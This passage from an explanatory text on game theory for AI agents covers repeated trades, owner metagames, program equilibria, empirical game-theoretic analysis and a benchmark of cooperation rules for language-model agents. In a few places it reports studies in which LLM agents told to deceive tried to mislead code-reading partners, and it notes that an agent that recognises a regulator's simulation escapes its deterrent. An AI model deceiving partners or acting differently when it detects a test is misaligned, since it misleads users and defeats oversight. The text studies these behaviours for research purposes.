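2. If it defects, it gets 3 now. The other agent then defects in every later trade, so the best it can do is to defect as well and get 1 each time. It expects 3 + δ + δ² + …, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ).
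3. Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2.

The agents face the same comparison at every trade until someone defects, so waiting to defect does not help. At δ = 1/2, the agents make two trades on average. Permanent retaliation therefore sustains cooperation even in quite short relationships.

Repetition also lets a smaller fine work. In a single trade, the fine has to exceed 1. In repeated trade with a fine of only 0.5, an agent that defects gets 2.5 once and then 0.5 in each later trade, and the same calculation shows that cooperation can last if δ is at least 1/4.

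However, constant defection is still an equilibrium. If Rose's agent defects in every trade whatever happens, Bill's agent gets 0 instead of 1 whenever it cooperates, and cooperating doesn't affect what Rose's agent does later. Its best reply is therefore to defect every time, for any δ. At δ = 0.9, for example, each owner expects a total of 20 in one equilibrium and 10 in another.

There are many other equilibria between and around them. At δ = 0.9, Bill's agent could keep its cap in the first and third of every five trades, while Rose's agent hands over a cap every time. Bill averages 2.4 per trade and Rose 1.2. If either agent departs from this pattern, both defect forever. Rose's agent does better by accepting the pattern than by ending it, because permanent defection would bring Rose only 1 per trade.

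The folk theorem generalises this. Each player has a minimum, which is the lowest average payoff to which the other players could hold it. For the caps this minimum is 1, because an agent can always defect. Any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, and that gives every player more than its minimum, is the result of some equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1.

A rule that makes cooperation an equilibrium won't necessarily lead agents to cooperate. Suppose a platform gives agents lasting identities and matches the same partners repeatedly, which raises δ from 0.3 to 0.9. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but constant defection and the lopsided arrangement are equilibria too. Before saying that the rule works, an analyst must either show that every equilibrium under it is acceptable or give a reason to expect a good one.

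Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that agents can fail even when each aims for a good equilibrium. Each may choose an equilibrium that slightly favors its own side, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good result. Bill's agent might expect to keep its cap in two trades out of five, while Rose's agent expects the reverse. Each would then treat the other's behavior as a breach and start retaliating. In experiments with repeated games, standard learning algorithms have tended to settle on mutual defection.

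Cooperation can also collapse suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so an agent that cheats one partner can lose the cooperation of others. As conditions changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped abruptly from everyone to no one. A designer who estimates δ at 0.55 in the cap game has very little room for error.

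### When owners choose the agents

An owner can also respond to a rule by replacing an agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, model this choice as a game, called a metagame. The players are the owners, their actions are the agents they could deploy, and each owner's payoff is the expected payoff from the agents' interaction, minus running costs.

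In one invented example, two owners deploy agents to bargain over a contract. The first chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. The second makes the same choice and also decides whether to give the agent a tool for looking up market prices, which helps it claim a larger share. The first owner's payoff comes first:

| Second owner's agent | First owner picks strong | First owner picks cheap |
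|---|---|---|
| **Strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Strong with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first owner does better with the cheap model whatever the second owner chooses, and the second owner does best with the cheap model and the tool whatever the first owner chooses. These choices form the only equilibrium, which gives each owner 3.90. Both would do better if they used strong models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23 respectively.

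If the platform bans the tool, both owners still choose cheap models, but the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85, and the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The second owner loses 0.05, so the ban is not a Pareto improvement and that owner has a reason to oppose it. The forecast is also fragile because this margin is small. If the tool cost the second owner 0.06 more, that owner would give it up without a ban.

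Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a metagame from recorded bargaining among 13 language models. Limiting both owners to Google's Gemini models raised total welfare by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded the old Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, there was a second equilibrium in which both owners chose it and welfare was lower than with no restriction.

In the contract example, learning leads the owners to the worse outcome, because each gains by moving toward it. The example counts against a common objection to such rules, that markets correct themselves as owners learn what works. Madmon and Tennenholtz do accept that intervention can do harm and is not always needed.

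Replicator dynamics is a simple way to model this learning. It assumes that strategies that earn more than average become a larger share of the population, for instance because owners copy successful agents. Take the repeated cap trade with δ = 2/3, which means three trades per pair on average, and suppose every agent either retaliates permanently or always defects. Over a whole relationship, an agent expects:

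| | Against a retaliator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Retaliator** | 6 | 2 |
| **Defector** | 5 | 3 |

Suppose 60% of the agents are retaliators and agents meet at random. One step of the calculation goes as follows:

1. A retaliator earns 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 on average.
2. A defector earns 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2.
3. The population average is 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 4.2 = 4.32.
4. To get each strategy's next share, multiply its current share by its earnings and divide by the average. The retaliators' share becomes 0.6 × 4.4/4.32, or about 61.1%.

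Repeating the step takes the retaliators toward 100%. But if they start at 40%, they earn 3.6 while the defectors earn 3.8, so the retaliators' share falls to 38.7% and keeps falling. The tipping point is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 50% here. If pairs can expect ten trades instead of three, retaliators take over from any starting share above one ninth. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, but far fewer starting points lead to it. A designer who knows roughly where the population starts therefore has a reason to expect cooperation if that share is above the tipping point.

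The result also depends on the game and on which strategies the analyst includes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, applied replicator dynamics to agents built on the model Kimi K2. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, those told simply to maximise their payoff took over the population.

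Replicator dynamics also assumes that more successful agents spread. But owners who don't notice that their agent is getting worse prices, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's office market, have no reason to replace it.

### Copies of the same agent

Game theory was developed to study people and firms, whose decisions analysts usually treat as independent. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that AI agents may need to be treated differently, because an agent can meet a copy of itself, read another agent's code, simulate that agent, or commit in advance to a course of action.

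Suppose Bill and Rose use agents built on the same model, and the agents trade only once. Each agent knows there is a probability *p* that the other will make the same choice. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what the other will do.

1. If Bill's agent cooperates, Rose's agent cooperates with probability *p*, so Bill expects 2*p*.
2. If Bill's agent defects, Rose's agent defects with probability *p* and cooperates otherwise, so Bill expects *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*.
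3. Cooperating is better if 2*p* > 3 − 2*p*, which means *p* > 3/4.

At *p* = 0.9, for example, cooperating brings an expected 1.8 and defecting 1.2.

Causal decision theorists object that Bill's agent cannot influence what Rose's agent does, so defecting is still the dominant strategy. If Bill's agent is inclined to cooperate, that is a good sign that Rose's agent will cooperate too, but acting on the inclination does not make Rose's agent any more likely to cooperate. Philosophers have disagreed about this conflict since Robert Nozick drew attention to it in 1969.

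The designer's decision can be simpler. If one company supplies both agents, its choice of how they treat copies causes both moves. Even a causal decision theorist at that company would have them cooperate, since that gives each owner a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If Bill and Rose can each modify their own agent, they face the same dilemma in the metagame of choosing those modifications.

Language models differ on this question too. Kundu and colleagues told models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often saying that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. Each figure comes from only ten samples.

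A platform could try to use this by publishing similarity scores, but a score alone doesn't specify what a non-matching agent will do. The threshold of 3/4 assumes that it will do the opposite. Kundu and colleagues found that models more often assumed a non-matching partner would defect. Cooperating then brings 2*p* and defecting brings 1, so the threshold drops to 1/2. Some models also responded to scores made of random noise, so someone could exploit them with a false score.

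### Readable code, simulation and commitment

Now suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program to make the trade, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Both submit this one:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The programs are identical, so both cooperate and each owner gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects, and Bill gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching programs if the other does not, so this is a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which owners choose programs. Owners can reach it in a single trade, without fines or future meetings. The analysis applies to the owners, so it needs no decision theory.

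The program is also fragile. If Rose's programmer adds a space, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Agents from different companies would hardly ever have identical code. Researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate, but such proofs are hard to produce for ordinary software. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program that cooperates with probability 1% and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but each has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so eventually it stops and both cooperate. A program that always defects gets only 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02 on average against this program.

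*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters, which predict what a program will do without an exact match or a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asking models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model in 2025 was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

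Reading code can support cooperation even if agents sometimes misjudge each other. Suppose an agent cooperates only if it judges the other to be a conditional cooperator, and it identifies both conditional cooperators and constant defectors correctly with probability *r*. If two conditional cooperators meet and their errors are independent, each owner expects 1 + *r*. An owner who submits a constant defector against a conditional cooperator expects 3 − 2*r*. Reading code therefore supports cooperation if *r* is above 2/3. At 88%, the owner of a conditional cooperator expects 1.88, and the owner of a constant defector expects 1.24. But an owner might write code designed to mislead the agent reading it, as the agents allowed to deceive tried to do in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments.

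Simulation can also help to enforce a rule. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that can't detect a harmful trading strategy on a real exchange, but can run copies of the trading agents on a simulated one and fine the owner of any agent whose copy uses the strategy. Suppose the strategy earns 10 on the real exchange and costs a fine of 100 in the simulation. An agent that can't tell the two apart does better to avoid the strategy if it thinks the probability that it is in the simulation is above 1/11. How it should calculate that probability is disputed, and the threat doesn't deter an agent that can recognise the simulation.

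Published code can also make an agent's promise binding, because a program does whatever its code specifies. The other side must still be sure that the published program is the one making the decision. Where the stakes are too high to commit all at once, agents can give up options in turn, each checking the other's last step before taking its own, much as countries do when dismantling warheads. The steps must be ordered so that neither side ever gains by stopping partway.

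Like repetition, readable code makes new equilibria possible without removing the old one, mutual defection. If Rose submits a program that always defects, Bill can do no better than to do the same. In experiments where standard learning algorithms played program games, they learned this equilibrium.

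## Building the game from simulations

We could write down the payoffs in all the examples so far, but we can't for most markets that AI agents will enter. A restaurant-booking agent might search, book or cancel at any moment while competing with thousands of others, and no formula gives the payoff of one strategy against a particular mix of other strategies. But a programmer can estimate these payoffs by building a simulated booking site, running agents on it and counting the tables each one gets.

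Empirical game-theoretic analysis turns such runs into a game. The analyst picks a few strategies, estimates their payoffs by simulation and looks for equilibria in the resulting matrix, called an empirical game. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of this work. The method suits agents that talk, such as the language models in *Game of Phones* (2026), which played telephone scammers and the people who bait them. The payoff of one tactic against another depended on how the conversation went, so the researchers estimated the matrix from simulated conversations.

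### From simulated auctions to a payoff table

The method is a loop:

1. Choose a small set of strategies for each player.
2. Simulate combinations of these strategies many times, because luck affects each run.
3. Average each player's results to estimate the payoffs.
4. Find the equilibria of the estimated game, exact or approximate.
5. Look for a strategy outside the set that would earn more against an equilibrium. If there is one, add it and go back to step 2.

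Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with an auction. Three bidders compete for three items, sold one after another by sealed bid, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. A complete strategy would specify a bid for every possible valuation and every history of earlier sales. The example uses something much simpler. A bidder works out how much the next item would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. Three bidders with three strategies make 27 combinations, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten are distinct. Averages over 10,000 runs gave these payoffs for one bidder:

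| Other two bidders | Bid 30% | Bid 50% | Bid 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both 30%** | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| **30% and 50%** | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| **30% and 70%** | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| **Both 50%** | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| **50% and 70%** | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| **Both 70%** | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 70% is the worst choice in every row. With that option removed, bidding 30% is the best choice in every remaining row, so the only equilibrium is for all three to bid 30%.

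Most empirical games are too large or too noisy for analysts to find an exact equilibrium, so they look for approximate ones. Suppose one bidder bids 30% and the other two bid 70%. Each of those two earns 25.6 and could earn 39.8 by dropping to 30%. This possible gain of 14.2 is the bidder's regret. An ε-equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing alone. In an exact Nash equilibrium, ε is 0.

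If all three bid 50%, each earns 36.8, and any one of them could earn 36.9 by switching to 30%. This is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1, and an analyst should treat it as a possible outcome. An owner may not bother to rebuild an agent for a gain of 0.1, and the gain may be simulation noise. If a bidder's payoff typically varies by 20 from one run to the next, an average over 10,000 runs is typically off by 0.2.

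Yet the seller earns two-thirds more in the second outcome, because the same bidders win the same items but pay 50% of the value instead of 30%. A small ε limits what players can gain by switching, but the outcome can still differ greatly from the exact equilibrium. The size of ε also has to be judged relative to the payoffs, since with ε = 1 every outcome of the cap trade would qualify as an ε-equilibrium.

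### Sampling error

With too few runs, a combination can look stable when it isn't. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random versions of a similar auction and tested all 27 combinations in each. With 100 runs per combination, many apparent equilibria were false, but these steadily disappeared as the number of runs rose to 1,000.

Suppose every estimated payoff is within *d* of the true one. A player with nothing to gain by switching in the estimated game can gain at most 2*d* in the true game, because the estimate may be *d* too high for its current strategy and *d* too low for the alternative. So an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is an ε-equilibrium of the true game, with ε = 2*d*. If a single run's payoff can vary over a range *c*, and there are *K* payoffs to estimate, then a sufficient number of runs per combination is

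*m* = *c*² ln(2*K*/δ) / (2*d*²)

This brings all the estimates within *d* with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the accepted chance of failure, not the chance of meeting again). For the 18 payoffs in the table, with *c* = 100, *d* = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 33,000 runs. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

Such guarantees are cautious. In a smaller auction with 20 runs per combination, a similar formula could guarantee only that the estimates were within 5.63 of the true values. Wellman and colleagues got a more useful figure by resampling. They redrew the recorded payoffs at random, allowing repeats, then rebuilt the matrix and recalculated how much a player could gain by leaving the supposed equilibrium. Over 50 rounds of resampling, the gain averaged 0.24, with a 95% limit of 0.72. The auction was simple enough to solve exactly, and the true gain was 0.01.

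An analyst can also correct for some of the luck. In the supply-chain competition, where agents assemble and sell PCs, high customer demand raises profits whatever strategy an agent uses. Adjusting the results for demand reduced the number of simulations needed by up to half.

Language models add their own randomness, since the same model can act differently in the same situation. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) treats the choice of model as a game between owners and examines how many independent repetitions are needed to separate real differences from this randomness.

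### Missing strategies

Running more simulations cannot correct for a strategy that the analyst left out. The survey gives an example of a two-player game with four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, whatever the other player does. Strategy 4 has payoffs of 4, 6, 8 and 4 against strategies 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively.

An analyst who includes only strategy 1 forecasts that both players will use it and get a payoff of 1 each. Either player could get 4 by switching to strategy 4, a gain of 3. When the analyst adds strategy 2, the forecast changes to both players using strategy 2, and the possible gain from switching to strategy 4 rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 5. The gain falls to zero only when the analyst adds strategy 4. Each forecast was an exact equilibrium of the game the analyst had built, so nothing in the matrix showed that the first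 three forecasts were getting worse.

An analyst who looked for the best response to the current equilibrium would have found strategy 4 immediately. In complex games, an analyst can search for a best response with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. A widely used version of this method, policy-space response oracles, trains a new strategy for each player against a chosen mix of the existing ones, adds it to the game and repeats. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a language model write the new strategies as code so that people can read them. In one simple auction, however, adding strategies at random was sometimes a faster way to explore the game than adding best responses.

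The first set of strategies still matters, because it shapes what the search finds. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) sampled pricing strategies from a larger set and simulated pairs of them from many starting points. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) asks a language model to propose the game itself. In the paper's example of people sharing a resource, the language model might offer only "high" and "low" extraction, where an expert would let them take any amount. The analysis could then never find an equilibrium at a moderate level.

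A matrix can also leave out what a rule changes, because each strategy is a single row or column and the matrix doesn't show who knew what at each point. For rules about information or the order of moves, *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes representing the empirical game as a tree, with a branch for each successive choice.

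### The supply-chain competition

Empirical mechanism design uses this method to compare rules. The analyst builds and solves an empirical game for each candidate rule, then scores the equilibria with the designer's welfare function, as in the two-stage model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) applies this approach to a game in which people choose which AI model will act for them. It solves the game for each combination of market rule and available models, and a regulator then picks the rule with the best expected result. The best rule can therefore change when a developer releases a new model.

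The 2004 supply-chain competition is an early case of researchers applying the method to a rule for autonomous agents. The organisers charged for storage to stop agents ordering most of their parts on the first day. Agents ordered early because suppliers had all their capacity free at the start of the simulated year and their prices were at their lowest. But if customers then wanted few PCs, every agent was left with parts it could not use, and in one semi-final heat in 2003 the agents made a loss on average. The rush also distracted from the problems the competition was meant to study, such as factory scheduling.

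For 2004 the organisers changed the suppliers' pricing, divided the customers into market segments and charged for storage. First-day orders still rose, even after the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold, at least in games where no agent blocked the others' orders. Either the programmers had misjudged the new rules, or heavy early buying was still the best response to them.

After the tournament, Kiekintveld and colleagues tried to find out which. They took their own agent, Deep Maize, and varied only the size of its first-day order, which could be zero or 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5 times its usual amount. Six agents, each using one of these six settings, can form 462 distinct combinations. The team wanted to compare five storage charges, from zero to 200% a year, which brought the total to 2,310 combinations.

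Each game took a lot of computing time to simulate. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007) reserved seven processors for an hour per game in their later study of the same competition, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*. At that rate, playing every combination ten times, one game after another, would take more than two and a half years.

The 2004 team instead searched about 10% of the combinations, which took 2,670 games over six months. For each charge, they first simulated ten random combinations. They then repeatedly picked the combination where, based on the results so far, agents had the least to gain by switching strategies, and simulated a switch they had not yet tested. If an agent gained a lot by switching, they moved on to a more promising combination. They also fitted three statistical models to the first batch of results and looked for equilibria in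 those models.

At the charge used in the final, estimates of the six agents' combined first-day orders ranged from 3.0 to 4.5 times Deep Maize's usual amount, depending on the method. Orders at the low end would commit about a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole year. The real agents ordered slightly more than the high end. Heavy early buying was thus a rational response to the new rules, though the agents may have bought too much.

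Higher charges did reduce early orders, but raising the charge from 200% to 320% a year made little further difference. When the team simulated a charge of 320%, the total was between 2.7 and 3.3, hardly lower than at 200%. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line had suggested a total below 2.0, which was still more than the organisers wanted. That estimate was wrong because it assumed that agents would keep responding to each increase as they had to earlier ones.

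If the organisers had had these results before the season, they would have known that the storage charge would help a little and then stop helping. They could have left the charge alone and changed the behaviour of the suppliers, whose low opening prices made early orders attractive. They did this the following year, in 2005, and Jordan and colleagues report that the deeper changes appeared to reduce the problem dramatically. But the organisers could not have run this analysis between rounds, because the qualifying and seeding rounds lasted two weeks each and the search took six months.

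The result is also approximate. The search treated a combination as stable if no agent was known to gain more than $2.5 million by switching, which is about a quarter of the $10.3 million average profit of the final's winner. The search also left 90% of the combinations untested, so other equilibria were possible. The main conclusion is more reliable than the individual estimates because the search and the statistical models showed the same pattern.

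The analysis was right about the storage charge, but it could not have predicted how FreeAgent won the final, because none of its six settings included an agent blocking its rivals' supplies. On the first day, FreeAgent asked suppliers for so many memory chips, motherboards and hard disks that they had nothing left to offer its rivals. It bought processors, the most expensive part, at low prices, but turned down the offers for the other parts and bought those later. Three rivals placed large new orders the next day and largely recovered. Botticelli, which turned down its first-day offers and waited, bought fewer than 12,000 processors, against about 40,000 for each of the top three agents. Deep Maize finished with more than 12,000 unsold processors because it lacked the parts to go with them.

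This test was unusually favourable in one respect, because the team ran its simulations on the same server software as the competition, so the simulated market worked the same way as the real one. A booking platform would also have to simulate its diners and restaurants, and errors in that model would affect every payoff, even if the platform ran more simulations.

### Call markets for fast and slow traders

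The designer of a stock exchange, for example, can choose between two kinds of market. Most exchanges trade continuously, matching orders as they arrive. If news changes what a share is worth, a fast trading program can accept an out-of-date offer before the slower trader who made it can withdraw it. A call market instead collects orders for a short period, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. Speed matters much less in a call market because nobody can see the waiting orders and trade against one before the others.

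In *Strategic Market Choice*, Wah, Hurd and Wellman (2015) asked whether traders would use a call market if a continuous one was also available. They simulated 21 fast and 21 slow traders. The fast traders returned to the market every 250 time steps on average and the slow ones every 500, so slow traders' orders were more often based on old information. The call market cleared every 100 steps. Each trader chose one market for the whole run and one of six bidding strategies to use there. The strategies differed mainly in how much profit the trader demanded on each order.

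If everyone else is in one market, a trader who joins the other has nobody to trade with, so everyone choosing the same market would be an equilibrium even if the other market were better. To avoid this, the team placed some background traders, whose profits did not count, in both markets.

The equilibria they found always had fast and slow traders in the same market. These are the traders' total gains in three settings where out-of-date orders were risky:

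| Background traders | Market chosen | Slow traders | Fast traders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few** | Call | 6,353 | 14,697 | 21,050 |
| **Few** | Continuous | 5,887 | 15,355 | 21,242 |
| **More** | Call | 6,202 to 6,532 | 13,790 to 13,909 | 19,992 to 20,441 |
| **More** | Continuous | 5,251 | 14,483 | 19,734 |
| **Most** | Call | 5,211 | 12,856 | 18,067 |

Slow traders do better in the call market than in continuous trading in both settings that allow a comparison, by 8% in the first and about 20% in the second, while fast traders do worse. In the first setting, fast traders lose more than slow traders gain, so a regulator who considers only traders' combined gains would slightly prefer continuous trading, but one who wants to protect slower investors would choose the call market. In a fourth setting, where old orders are safer because prices return to normal quickly, slow traders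 gain only about 2% on average.

Opening a call market may not by itself attract any traders. With few background traders, it was also an equilibrium for everyone to stay in the continuous market. With the most background traders, the team found only the call-market equilibrium. A regulator who wants traders to move to the call market might therefore do more by making sure it is busy at the start than by adjusting how often it clears.

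The simulations also show that slow traders would tend to avoid fast traders, who would follow them. When there are few background traders and the other slow traders are evenly divided between the markets, a slow trader's best response is always the call market if all the fast traders are in the continuous market. If the fast traders are all in the call market instead, the call market is the slow trader's best response in only 31% of cases. When all the slow traders are in one market, a fast trader's best response is always to join them.

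*Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets* simulates a very fast trader that profits when prices in two continuous markets briefly differ. Replacing both markets with call markets removed that opportunity and increased the traders' total gains.

To make the calculation manageable, Wah and colleagues simulated all 42 traders but considered only combinations in which most of them acted in blocks of seven or ten. This shortcut produced some supposed equilibria in which a trader would have gained by moving to the other market. They ran each combination at least 5,000 times, and usually 20,000, so sampling error is a smaller concern than the choice of strategies. Traders could not change markets during a run or choose when to submit an order, so the model leaves out the last-moment rush to react to news that critics of call markets expect before each clearing.

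## Comparing rules on language-model agents

The simulated stock traders used bidding strategies that researchers had written for one kind of market and that would be useless in any other game. A language-model agent can read a description of an unfamiliar rule and decide how to act under it, so a researcher can put the same agents under several rules and compare the results. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for four kinds of rule that could help self-interested agents cooperate: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

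### Four social dilemmas

The team tested each rule on four games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the cap trade.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. If both choose 5, each earns 5, but a seller who drops to 4 earns 6, so the two undercut each other down to 2, much like the agents that chose the quality of a shared service.

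In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 into a shared pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.5. If nobody does, each keeps 1. A contribution of 1 returns only 0.5 to the player who makes it, so keeping the money is the dominant strategy.

In the trust game, a business owner already holds $1 of an investor's money, and the investor decides whether to hand over another $4. The business quadruples whatever it holds. Without seeing the investor's choice, the owner decides whether to share the result equally. If the investor hands over the $4 and the owner shares, each gets $10. But the owner always earns more by keeping everything, so an investor who expects this keeps the $4, and each ends up with $4.

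With no added rule, the newer models defected almost every time in all four games, much as Kundu and colleagues found for the single Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money about 80% of the time.

### Four kinds of rule

All four rules leave the original actions available and bring in no money from outside.

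Under repetition, two agents keep playing each other, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see what both did in the last three rounds. In the cap trade, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 immediately. If its partner then defects for at least three rounds, the agent loses an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, so defecting leaves it worse off overall.

Under the reputation rule, agents change partners every round and see the new partner's record. Suppose Rose's agent defected against Carl's agent by keeping its cap, and is now paired with Bill's agent. In the simple version, Bill's agent sees only that Rose's agent defected. In the fuller version, it also sees what Carl's agent had done earlier. If Carl's agent had been cheating people, Rose's agent may have been punishing it.

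Under mediation, an agent may hand its decision to a third party, called a mediator, whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator will hand over both caps if both agents delegate, but will not hand over the cap if only one does. If Rose's agent delegates, Bill's agent gets 2 by delegating too, 1 by keeping its cap and 0 by handing it over. If Rose's agent acts for itself, delegating has the same effect for Bill's agent as keeping its cap, which is better than handing it over. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting for itself. A mediator that handed over the cap of an agent that delegated alone would fail, because Bill's agent could keep its own cap and get Rose's too.

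A contract sets a payment between the players for each action, and takes effect only if every player signs. For example, an agent that hands over its cap might receive 2 from the other player.

1. If both agents cooperate, the payments cancel out and each owner gets 2.
2. If only Bill's agent defects, Bill gets 3 − 2 = 1 and Rose gets 0 + 2 = 2.
3. If both defect, nobody pays and each owner gets 1.

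Cooperating now brings 2 and defecting brings 1, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would work, the same threshold as for a fine, but here the money goes to the other owner. Such contracts need something both sides value and can transfer, and Tewolde and colleagues point out that this often doesn't exist.

The agents themselves wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each agent proposed a plan or contract, then voted for any proposals it approved of. The proposal with the most votes was used, with ties broken at random.

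### What theory predicts for the four rules

The team proved a theorem that covers all four kinds of rule. If a combination of actions would give every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game, then mediation and contracts each have an equilibrium with those higher payoffs. So do repetition and the fuller version of reputation, if the chance of another round is high enough. The proof resembles that of the folk theorem. Everyone plays the combination with higher payoffs, and if anyone departs from it, everyone returns to the original equilibrium.

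These equilibria are subgame perfect: the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, so an agent that threatens to punish a cheat would have good reason to follow through. For simple reputation, the team proved only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, where a threat can deter cheating even if carrying it out would be a mistake. Punishing a cheat requires defecting, and under simple reputation the punisher's next partner can't tell this from cheating. With fuller records, agents can treat a defection as bad only if the victim was in good standing.

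However, fuller records have this advantage only when agents see the whole history. The experiments showed agents only the last three rounds, and the team proved only the weaker result for repetition and reputation with such a limit. The theorem also doesn't eliminate the bad equilibria, including the one in which everyone defects and rejects every contract.

### How much the agents cooperated

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. The team prompted each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names such as A0 and A1. They ran every possible match-up three times, including each model against itself, except in the tests of reputation, where partners had to keep changing. The agents made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

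The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Fuller reputation** | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Simple reputation** | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
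| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts have the best average, but much of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two perform almost equally well, and in the trust game, repetition does better than either.

The ranking changes again in the stag hunt, which is not a social dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but each can catch something smaller alone. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so the agents only need to coordinate on it. Simple reputation averaged 4.96 out of 5, repetition 4.79, mediation 4.71 and contracts 4.33, compared with 3.67 with no rule. GPT-4o and Qwen still often failed to reach the better equilibrium under contracts, and the team suggests that contracts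 may be too complicated for weaker models.

An average also doesn't show how the gains are divided. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had kept their money, though its result varied widely between repeats. The team described Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

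Tewolde and colleagues then simulated owners switching to the models that earned more, starting with equal shares of the six models and running 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. With no rule, average welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative agents died out. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1.00 with mediation and contracts. The team left out reputation because an agent's payoff then depends on the whole changing group of partners, so there is no fixed table of match-up payoffs.

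These final figures are encouraging for a designer who worries that competition will destroy cooperation, because here competition increased it. Welfare rose because models that had handled the rule badly lost their share of the population. No model learned to handle it better, since the calculation reused the payoffs from the original match-ups. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o would earn only 0.25 against the final population. A platform whose users keep their old agents should expect results closer to the first set of figures.

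### Why the results differ between rules

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists under each rule, but not how hard that equilibrium is to reach. Once both agents have signed a good contract, each needs to notice only that cooperating gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does. Under repetition, an agent has to expect its partner to return cooperation and punish defection. Under reputation, it has to expect this of strangers, who must also interpret its record correctly.

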